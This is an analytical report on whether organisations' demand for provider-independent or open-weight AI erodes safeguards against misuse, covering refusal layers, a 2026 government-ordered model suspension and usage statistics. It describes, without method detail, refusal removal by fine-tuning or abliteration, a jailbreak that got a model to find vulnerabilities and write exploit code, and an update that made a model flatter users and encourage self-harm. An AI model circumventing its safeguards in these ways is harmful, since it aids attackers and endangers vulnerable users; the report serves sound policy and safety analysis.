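# Does demand for provider-independent AI weaken safeguards against misuse?

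## What is provider-independent AI, and which safeguards depend on a provider?

Provider-independent AI is artificial intelligence that an organisation can keep using if any one supplier fails, changes its terms or is ordered to stop. Most people and firms instead send requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, and that company's computers return an answer. The company can end the service at any time, and in June 2026 customers lost access to two Claude models. It can use the same power to cut off a fraudster, and it checks requests for signs of misuse. If an organisation can use AI without the company, these safeguards may no longer apply to it.

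### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets these through training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Running the trained model on a new request is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can do this, with or without the developer's permission.

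A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights secret, so that people can use it only through services the developer controls or licenses. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces (channels through which a customer's own software sends requests), to releases that include the weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. It counts the first four levels as closed. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are at the fifth level, where the weights are public but little else is. People often loosely call such models "open source", although the developers withhold the training data and code. The distinction matters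 little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its own interface, and it released the weights last, after the safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI had every control that the provider of a closed model has.

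Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that the model's drafts follow the house style. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusal removal is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that has this result. It is inexpensive, and practitioners often call the variant that needs no training abliteration. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive such deliberate changes.

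Closed models can also be fine-tuned, through services that some companies sell. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the experiments in which fine-tuning defeated safeguards used these services. A company that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect the training data and monitor what the customer does with the resulting model, but nobody has that oversight when the customer has the model's weights.

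A downloaded model can be self-hosted, meaning it runs on machines the user owns or controls, or it can be run by an inference provider. Inference providers are companies that run models, often open-weight ones, and sell access to them much as OpenAI sells access to its own. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, calls these companies an important part of the ecosystem and proposes a way to audit them. Audits are needed because customers see only the text that comes back and cannot inspect the model that produced it. In tests on seven hosted services, the size of the worst departures from the reference model varied between services. A customer who gets an open-weight model from an inference provider therefore still has a provider, and that provider decides what actually runs.

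### Independence does not require self-hosting

Provider independence is the ability to keep using AI when a supplier drops out. A firm already has considerable independence if it has contracts with two closed-model companies and software that works with either. A firm that uses an open-weight model through an inference provider has more, because a competitor could soon serve the same model. Self-hosting provides the most independence, though the firm still relies on others for chips and electricity. It is easy to confuse independence with self-hosting, and this confusion distorts most estimates of how much independence reduces safety.

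What organisations actually buy under the name of independence is mostly some form of diversification. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, surveyed products that companies market to governments as "AI sovereignty". Among the large American cloud companies they found three kinds:

- clouds that the American company runs itself, with added controls such as encryption keys that the customer keeps elsewhere;
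- clouds that a local partner operates on American technology, such as France's S3NS, which the Thales group majority-owns and which runs on Google's software;
- clouds disconnected from the company's global network, on the customer's own premises or in secure facilities, mostly for defence and critical infrastructure.

OpenAI offers governments local hosting of its closed models, which they can adapt but cannot inspect or retrain on their own. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often change the form of dependence without ending it. This is somewhat reassuring about misuse, because a ministry can announce a sovereign AI programme while every request it makes still goes to a closed model with its developer's safeguards. The number of organisations that want independence therefore overstates how many have left those safeguards. Open-weight use also overstates how many organisations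 have no provider, because some that use open-weight models still have one.

### The layers of protection

No single safeguard stops a determined person. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It therefore uses defence in depth, with several independent layers, so that a request that gets through one may fail at the next. For Claude Fable 5, the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow in what they unlock or very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch the ones that worked.

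The innermost layer is the trained refusal, a habit of declining harmful requests that the developer instils in training and that is stored in the weights. It stops the person who simply asks. It needs no staff and no network connection, and it travels with the file. Its weakness is that anyone who can change the file can change the habit. (A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model without refusals has less to give away. That too is a property of the weights.)

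Filters on inputs and outputs are separate from the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful cybersecurity requests during a conversation. A filter can stop a request that the model failed to refuse, because wording that gets past the model may not get past a separate program.

Identity checks establish who is using a model. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses. An individual shows a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks deter people who will not attach their name to a request, and make it harder for someone to return after a ban. They also let a provider relax restrictions for verified users, where it would otherwise have to apply one level of caution to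 everyone. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how verified security professionals can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's model that refuses fewer requests related to security work.

By monitoring accounts, a provider can detect misuse that no single request reveals. One question about a company's email system looks innocent, but two hundred from one account, followed by a request for a convincing invoice, look suspicious. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects and investigates suspicious activity, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and uses what it learns to strengthen its defences. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A later report on operations it disrupted up to August 2026 (Anthropic,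 2026) describes cases in seven areas, including scams, surveillance, influence operations and biological misuse. Both reports cover only misuse that Anthropic caught, so they do not show how much it missed or where the banned users went next.

A provider's monitoring has gaps even when the model is closed. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who is using its models, and for what purpose, when a customer reaches them through another company's platform. It may also limit access to its more permissive models when a customer's terms forbid it from retaining requests.

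The outermost layer of safeguards is the power to repair or withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and hoped that people would switch. Download sites can delete a dangerous model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual users, but deletion does not affect copies that people already have.

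Everything in this list except the refusal is a provider-side safeguard, meaning that it is outside the weights and works only while someone controls the user's access to the model. Tse and colleagues found this when they reviewed an earlier risk framework written for closed models. Its tools for medium-risk models were identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment, all of which depend on a developer controlling the interface.

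### Which layers survive in each arrangement

The table sets the layers against four ways of getting AI.

| Arrangement | Trained refusals | Input and output filters | Identity checks | Monitoring and bans | Power to patch or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from one provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the provider asks | Yes | Yes |
| Closed models from several providers | Yes | Yes, each provider's own | Yes, separately at each | Yes, but each provider sees only its share of the use | Yes, each for its own model |
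| Open-weight model run by an inference provider | Yes, unless someone has altered the weights | Only if the inference provider adds them | Only if the inference provider asks | Only if the inference provider watches | In part: it can change or drop the model on its own service, but copies elsewhere remain |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Yes, until the user removes them | Only if the user installs them | Only the user's own log-ins | Only the user's own records | No outsider can; the user may update or not |

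The first two rows are nearly identical. An organisation can protect itself against the loss of a supplier and keep almost all the safeguards, although each provider sees somewhat less of what the customer is doing overall.

Public discussion tends to overlook the third row. Like the developer of a closed model, an inference provider runs requests through its own machines, so it can filter them, log them and close accounts. In *Beyond Training*, a classification of twenty ways to govern AI while it is in use, Ansari (2026) finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. A model that has lost its refusals might therefore still run behind a working filter. But Ansari also finds that such mechanisms are ready for use only where the company running the model cooperates. Each inference provider sets its own policy on filtering and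 monitoring, so two firms that serve the same model file can differ in whether they do either.

In the fourth row, "only if the user installs them" covers both individuals who run a model for themselves and organizations that run one for their staff. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that anyone can trivially disable the filters that developers ship with open weights, but that these filters are useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. A criminal running a model at home will switch the filter off, but a hospital clerk who might misuse the model can't easily do so because someone else administers the server.

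### The claim as a chain

The worry about provider independence is that demand for it leads organisations to move away from closed models, that this move puts their use of AI under weaker safeguards, and that weaker safeguards lead to more misuse.

Demand for provider-independent AI may not lead to misuse, because any of the steps between them can fail to happen. Organisations may want independence but stay with their current provider, or add a second closed one. Those that do move may choose an inference provider with decent filters or build their own filters. Even when safeguards are lost, the users may have no intention of causing harm.

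The chain also combines two effects that need different evidence. The direct effect is the change in safeguards on the use that moves. If a hospital that summarises patient letters with a closed model switches to an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company filters those requests or looks for odd patterns in them any more. That is a loss of protection, but how much misuse follows depends on three quantities multiplied together: how much use moves, what share of it is malicious, and what share of the malicious use the old provider would have stopped but the new arrangement lets through. For a hospital, the malicious share is presumably tiny but not zero, since employees sometimes misuse their access and intruders steal passwords.

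The indirect effect is the change in what malicious users can get because other people's demand has grown. A fraudster who never used the hospital's provider can already download an open-weight model, and the hospital's move removes no safeguard that applied to him. He benefits only if demand from many hospitals, banks and ministries leads to something that would not otherwise exist, such as a stronger open-weight model, cheaper hosting or software that makes self-hosting easy for an amateur.

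Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get from ordinary public sources. Marginal risk is the extra risk a technology adds beyond what malicious users could already do with existing tools, including other models. A new open-weight model could give a fraudster much more help than a search engine but add little marginal risk if last year's model wrote his emails just as well. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the one before, can add up to a large increase in overall risk.

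## Why do organisations want to be independent of AI providers?

Since June 2026, people arguing for independence have usually started with Anthropic switching off two of its models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It switched off both models three days later.

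### The June 2026 shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to the two models in a directive received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order cited national security and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everybody. All its other models stayed available, so customers could send the same requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and get less capable answers.

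The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers a 2018 export-control law the most likely legal basis, because that law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

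The reason for the order was a jailbreak whose seriousness is disputed. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order only kept attackers from capabilities they could get elsewhere. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evidence for comparison.

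On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to test future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 now blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and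 Fallout* (2026).

The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have built an essential service on it. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns complaining that British companies were "testing" the model and hospitals were "piloting" it. But the precedent alarmed people. According to DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

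### Reactions in Europe and India

European politicians responded within a day, and most asked for European models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". He and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella both pointed to the French developer Mistral. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder. The Decoder also found that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

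The wish for independence predated the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a package of laws on technological sovereignty that the Commission had proposed nine days earlier, on 3 June. Its procurement rules are modest, as only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026) in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously until that weekend, and that most executives he speaks to still put cost and performance first.

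India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and Tata Consultancy Services had announced a plan to train 50,000 employees on Claude the day before the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that the investor Mohandas Pai then called for a sovereign AI fund of about $5 billion a year, while Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to adopt smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Others, including Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, would rather see India build applications than its own frontier models, according to Outlook Business. By 25 June the US government had assured India of continued access, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). That assurance depends on the goodwill of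 the government that issued the order.

Only Vembu's remedy leads directly to open-weight models. A European company could free its customers from US government control while selling a closed model with every provider-side safeguard in place. Adding a second American supplier would not free them, because the US government can order both suppliers to stop. DeepLearning.AI notes that OpenAI had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release. Downloaded weights are the strongest protection against this kind of failure, because no foreign government can recall the file. But a law-abiding company would still have to stop using them if its own government banned them. Shekar Ayyar, the head of the networking company Arrcus, warns in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* that Western users could lose the right to use Chinese models,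 as happened with Huawei's equipment.

### Outages, blacklists and data retention

Most interruptions have nothing to do with governments. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all failed at once. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Many ChatGPT users probably lost service for less time than that, because *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI applied a fix after about 34 minutes, though more errors followed later.

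OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceXAI, and ITPro reported in May that Anthropic was renting the entire capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre. A shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages is therefore plausible, but none of the companies has confirmed one. A customer with contracts for both services might have been relying on the same data centre for each.

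A second supplier also helps only if the customer's software can already switch to it, as Ticong points out. Even so, an outage of a few hours is a weak reason to buy servers and run a model on them, since an organisation's own servers fail too. Setting up and testing a fallback makes much more sense.

A customer can also lose access to a model for political reasons while everyone else keeps using it. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the June order must be understood in light of this dispute. Just Security reports the connection as speculation, and the public evidence does not confirm it. A defence contractor could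 have protected itself from the label's effects by keeping a second supplier of closed models.

The dispute over customers' data bears more directly on safeguards. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated. Anthropic said it cannot spot misuse spread over many sessions and accounts without a stored record. In August, OpenAI instead previewed a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without exposing the customer's text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

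Customers disliked the rule. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". That is only one unnamed source, and Anthropic's own admissions are stronger evidence because they go against its interest. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, acknowledges that many customers found retention difficult, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic then announced an arrangement in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and automated warnings go to the customer's staff. Until that is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with no retention. Customer pressure has therefore already loosened a safeguard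 on a closed model, at least temporarily, without customers having to leave Anthropic.

### Cost, privacy, customisation and national policy

Resilience, the ability to keep working when a supplier fails, is only one reason to want independence from a provider. Some organisations want to lower their bills or keep confidential text on their own systems. Others want to fine-tune a model in ways that a closed provider does not allow. Some answer to a government that prefers domestic technology. These motives overlap, and people often call all of them "control" or "sovereignty", but they lead to different purchases. A company that wants resilience may be content with a second closed model. One that wants to save money can rent an open-weight model from an inference provider or choose a cheaper closed model. Wanting to keep text away from every outsider leads most directly to self-hosting.

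In most surveys, organisations put cost and control of their data ahead of continued access. Fortune (2024) reported an investor's survey from early in the AI boom in which businesses widely cited control and customisation as well as cost. "Control" meant keeping their data secure and understanding why a model gave a certain answer, not protection against being cut off.

McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, produced with Mozilla and the McGovern foundation, drew on more than 700 technology leaders in 41 countries in early 2025. It lists potential savings, a better understanding of the model and the interest of developers as attractions, and 60% of decision-makers reported lower implementation costs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also sponsored a survey of developers by the research firm SlashData in May 2026. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives the sample as 1,494,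 but Mozilla gives it as more than 950. Mozilla also stresses cost, with prices falling as much as 50-fold in three years. Because Mozilla campaigns for open technology, its finding that businesses still favour closed systems is more believable than its findings in favour of open ones. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that businesses favour closed systems because open models are harder to deploy, support and govern.

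Worry about suppliers is more prominent in the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report*, which had more than 700 respondents and opens its findings with vendor lock-in. But the survey covers open-source software in general, and its respondents already use it. Worry about lock-in is also partly about price, since a customer who cannot leave has little bargaining power.

The survey closest to the question comes from CUDO Compute, a cloud company that benefits when customers look for alternatives to the large American cloud providers. Birchall reports that 46% of its UK respondents said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, against 36% overall, while 43% said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. She gives no sample size. The 46% also does not measure departures from closed models, because a British firm can keep its work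 at home by using an American closed model in a London data centre.

Other vendors' surveys warrant more caution. Cloudian, which sells on-premises storage, found that companies are moving AI onto their own premises. Its marketing chief attributed this to sensitive data, predictable costs and speed, which are reasonable motives but also the selling points of Cloudian's products. Executives' claims warrant the same caution. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told companies that they pay for AI twice, "once with money" and again with the knowledge they reveal, and Alex Karp of Palantir made a similar case. Fortune (2026) notes that this argument is good for both men's businesses; Palantir sells a platform on which customers can use any model without exposing their data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they do not train on business customers' data.

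### How much of the demand is about resilience

Governments are probably motivated mainly by a combination of resilience and national policy. In June they complained about who can switch the technology off, a concern that a lower price would not have addressed. For most companies, resilience looks secondary. It strengthens the case for independence when they already have reasons of cost or confidentiality, but it seldom justifies the extra work alone.

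The McKinsey and Mozilla surveys predate the June order, so companies may care more about access now. The little evidence published since then does not show a large shift. IT Brew spoke to software companies about open-weight models in August, and the testing company SmartBear wanted to know whether it could deliver the same value for less. Forlini's examples from October are mainly about confidentiality.

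There are only anecdotes about customers leaving because of the shutdown, and few of them describe a completed move. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that "the conversation has changed". He stands to gain from such conversations, and they don't show that customers have moved. Nobody has published a count of organisations that gave up a closed model after June because they feared losing it.

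The mix of motives matters for safeguards because providers can address some motives more easily than others. An organisation that fears losing access can add a second closed supplier and give up few safeguards. An organisation that does not want outsiders to read its requests objects to the monitoring itself, however innocent its reasons, so a more reliable service will not persuade it to return.

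## How much use has moved to open-weight models, and how much of it is self-hosted?

Open-weight models now process most of the text on OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, two services that publish usage figures. Large companies still spend most of their AI money on closed models. These findings are compatible, mainly because open-weight models are much cheaper. Self-hosting is the hardest part to estimate because neither service's figures include models that companies run on their own servers.

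Most of the figures are in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and providers usually charge by the token.

### The shift on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a routing service that lets developers connect their software once and then send each request to any of several hundred models, closed or open-weight, from more than 60 providers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The team, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), examined only which model answered each request, who ran it and how many tokens it used, and did not read the requests themselves.

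Closed models from outside China averaged about 70% of weekly tokens over that period. Open-weight models' share rose to about a third by late 2025, jumping whenever a developer released a strong model, such as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2. The gains lasted beyond the release weeks, which Aubakirova and colleagues took as a sign of real use and not just curiosity.

Chinese developers supplied much of the growth. Their open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They also displaced American open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that, among the ten most popular open models on OpenRouter each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Meta's models had 37% of those tokens in January 2025 and had dropped out of the top ten a year later.

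The open-weight share has risen well above the roughly 30% at which Aubakirova and colleagues thought it had settled. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) adds up OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest developers. Closed models led by 60 to 40 in March 2026, and open-weight models led by the same margin by mid-June. In August, eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By November the open-weight share was 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a machine-written digest of a post by Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models.

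Some customers surely switched from closed models, but most of the open-weight volume on OpenRouter is additional work. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the service's total at 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 and 210 trillion in a week of November 2026. If closed models had about 73% of the first total and 28% of the second, their weekly volume grew about eleven-fold, from roughly 5 trillion tokens to 59 trillion, even as their share fell. Work that never ran on a closed model has not lost a closed provider's safeguards, although some of it would have gone to a closed model if there had been no cheap alternative.

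### How far OpenRouter can be trusted as a guide

OpenRouter carries a small part of the world's AI use. Yicai Global points out that its data exclude developers' own interfaces, the large cloud platforms, consumer apps such as ChatGPT and anything that runs on a company's premises. A comparison with one inference provider gives a sense of scale. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that its customers have customised. OpenRouter's total for all models works out at about 30 trillion a day. (The Fireworks number is the company's own, from its customer conference, and Lambert calls all measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".)

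OpenRouter's users are also unusual. They are largely developers who can change models from one request to the next, so they move to a cheaper model faster than a bank would. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that the company's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models took over. Much of the use has little to do with organisations. Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative roleplay and coding were among the largest categories.

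The volume is also concentrated. In the November week that Yicai Global describes, two versions of one inexpensive DeepSeek model accounted for 80 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens. Software that runs unattended can use very many tokens, so a few heavy customers can shift the totals. For assessing misuse, the number of people or organisations that changed models would be more informative than the number of tokens, because a fraudster needs very few tokens to write a convincing email.

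Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Its traffic comes from products already in use, so it is somewhat closer to ordinary business. The shift to open-weight models came later there. Their share of tokens was 11% in April and 29% in June (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). It reached 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026) and 56% in August (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026), and had passed 70% by 19 October (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026). The June and July figures count only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so the true share in those months was probably higher.

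However, Vercel's customers also choose models through a router, and Vercel says that switching takes a change to one line of code. Switching would be much harder for a hospital that has a three-year contract and would have to repeat its security review.

### What larger companies report

Surveys of larger companies in 2025 gave a very different picture. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that open-source models ran 13% of AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. Respondents cited weaker performance, difficult deployment and reluctance to use services from Chinese companies. The firm surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025. Its report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put the open-source share at 11% and the share of Chinese open models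 at 1%.

The three numbers do not all measure the same thing, so they may not show a steady decline. The 13% is a share of workloads. The 11% is an estimate of spending, which Menlo derived from workloads and checked against companies' published accounts. Because open-weight models are cheap, measuring spending instead of workloads would lower their share even if usage had not changed. Menlo's wider market totals also leave out chips and the cost of running models, which are what a company pays for when it uses free weights.

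*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a16z's survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies. Over a third preferred closed models, a larger share than in March 2024, while almost two-thirds did not express that preference. Those who preferred closed models cited the pace of improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff and, to a16z's surprise, data security. The survey also found that 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Before the June shutdown, many large companies may therefore already have had some protection against losing a supplier, and they could have had it without leaving closed models.

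Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so both firms have a financial interest in the findings. Their interests are mixed, though, because Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter and a16z staff helped write the OpenRouter study. The samples are a bigger problem, because the a16z survey did not select companies at random and may over-represent those furthest ahead with AI. All these surveys also predate the rise of open-weight models in the spring and summer of 2026.

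More recent spending data show a small shift toward open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports on customers of Ramp, an American company that handles business expenses. Of those that bought AI, 6.1% paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms are inference providers, which companies use to access open-weight models. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that this growth had not reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, Anthropic gained more business customers than any other developer.

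Executives gave a similar account in August. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes Scott Likens, who leads AI engineering at the consultancy PwC. He said open-weight models were among his clients' top three topics, but "I don't see it at scale at this point". The article also quotes several software companies that were still testing the models. Tanium, a security company, found an open-weight model as good as closed ones on some tasks but had not decided how to govern its use. Smartsheet still ran mostly on models from Anthropic and Amazon.

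Some companies have gone well past testing open-weight models. Thomson Reuters announced in August that a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen would take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built a new model on Kimi K3 after years of customising closed models. Roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. By November, Fireworks had reported that its traffic from customised models had more than doubled since the summer. This evidence seems to fit heavy use by a minority of companies better than a general move to open-weight models.

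Developers' survey answers also suggest that trials of open models outnumber finished products. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Open-weight models can have a large share of tokens and a small share of spending if their tokens cost less. Suppose they process 60 of every 100 tokens, at a tenth of the price of closed models. If a closed token costs one unit, customers spend 40 units on closed models and 6 on open-weight models, so open-weight models receive 6/46, or about 13%, of the spending.

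If open-weight models have a share *t* of tokens and their price is a fraction *p* of the price of closed models, their share of spending is *tp* / (*tp* + 1 − *t*). If the token and spending shares are known, the formula can be solved for *p*. Vercel's data allow this for three months of 2026.

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Implied price relative to closed models |
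|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About a tenth |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About a sixth |
| August | 56% | 14% | About an eighth |

Vercel's August figures were therefore very close to those in the invented example. The ratio rose in July because customers had started using more expensive open-weight models. Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel describes them as the first open-weight models to handle a meaningful share of the work that used to go to closed models.

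The result depends heavily on the price ratio. The November figures for OpenRouter put open-weight prices at about a quarter of closed ones. With 71.7% of tokens, that would come to 39% of spending, which is no longer small. (The quarter appears to be an average of list prices, and customers who favour the cheapest models pay less than that.)

Price cannot explain the whole gap between the surveys and OpenRouter's figures. Menlo's 13% from mid-2025 is a share of workloads rather than spending, so it can be compared directly with token shares, and it is well below OpenRouter's figures for late that year. The rest of the gap must come from who was surveyed and when. Large American companies were slower to adopt open-weight models than the developers on OpenRouter, and the surveys took place before the largest increases.

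Token share is the better of the two measures for judging the direct effect on safeguards, because a cheap request can do as much harm as an expensive one. But the relevant figure is open-weight models' share of all AI use, and the combined traffic of OpenRouter and Vercel is far from a representative sample of that.

### Usage before and after 12 June 2026

On OpenRouter, the main shift to open-weight models came before Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If fear of losing access were driving the shift, use of these models should have risen faster afterwards. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that by 14 April, Chinese open-weight developers had more than half of the tokens among the nine largest vendors. Yicai Global reported that by 22 November, Chinese models, most of which have open weights, had led for 30 consecutive weeks, or since around the start of May. *The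 Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), a post dated 2 June and revised in August, puts open-weight models' share of tokens at 69.1%.

Growth in open-weight models' share also seems to have slowed after the shutdown. Dirac's count rose by 20 points between March and mid-June. The November figure of 71.7% is only 12 points higher, five months later. If 69.1% is the right starting point for June, the later rise is under 3 points. These sources count slightly different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but none of them suggests that June was a turning point.

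On Vercel, the open-weight share almost tripled between April and June, but most of the rise to over 70% came afterwards. Based on timing alone, the shutdown could have contributed to the rise.

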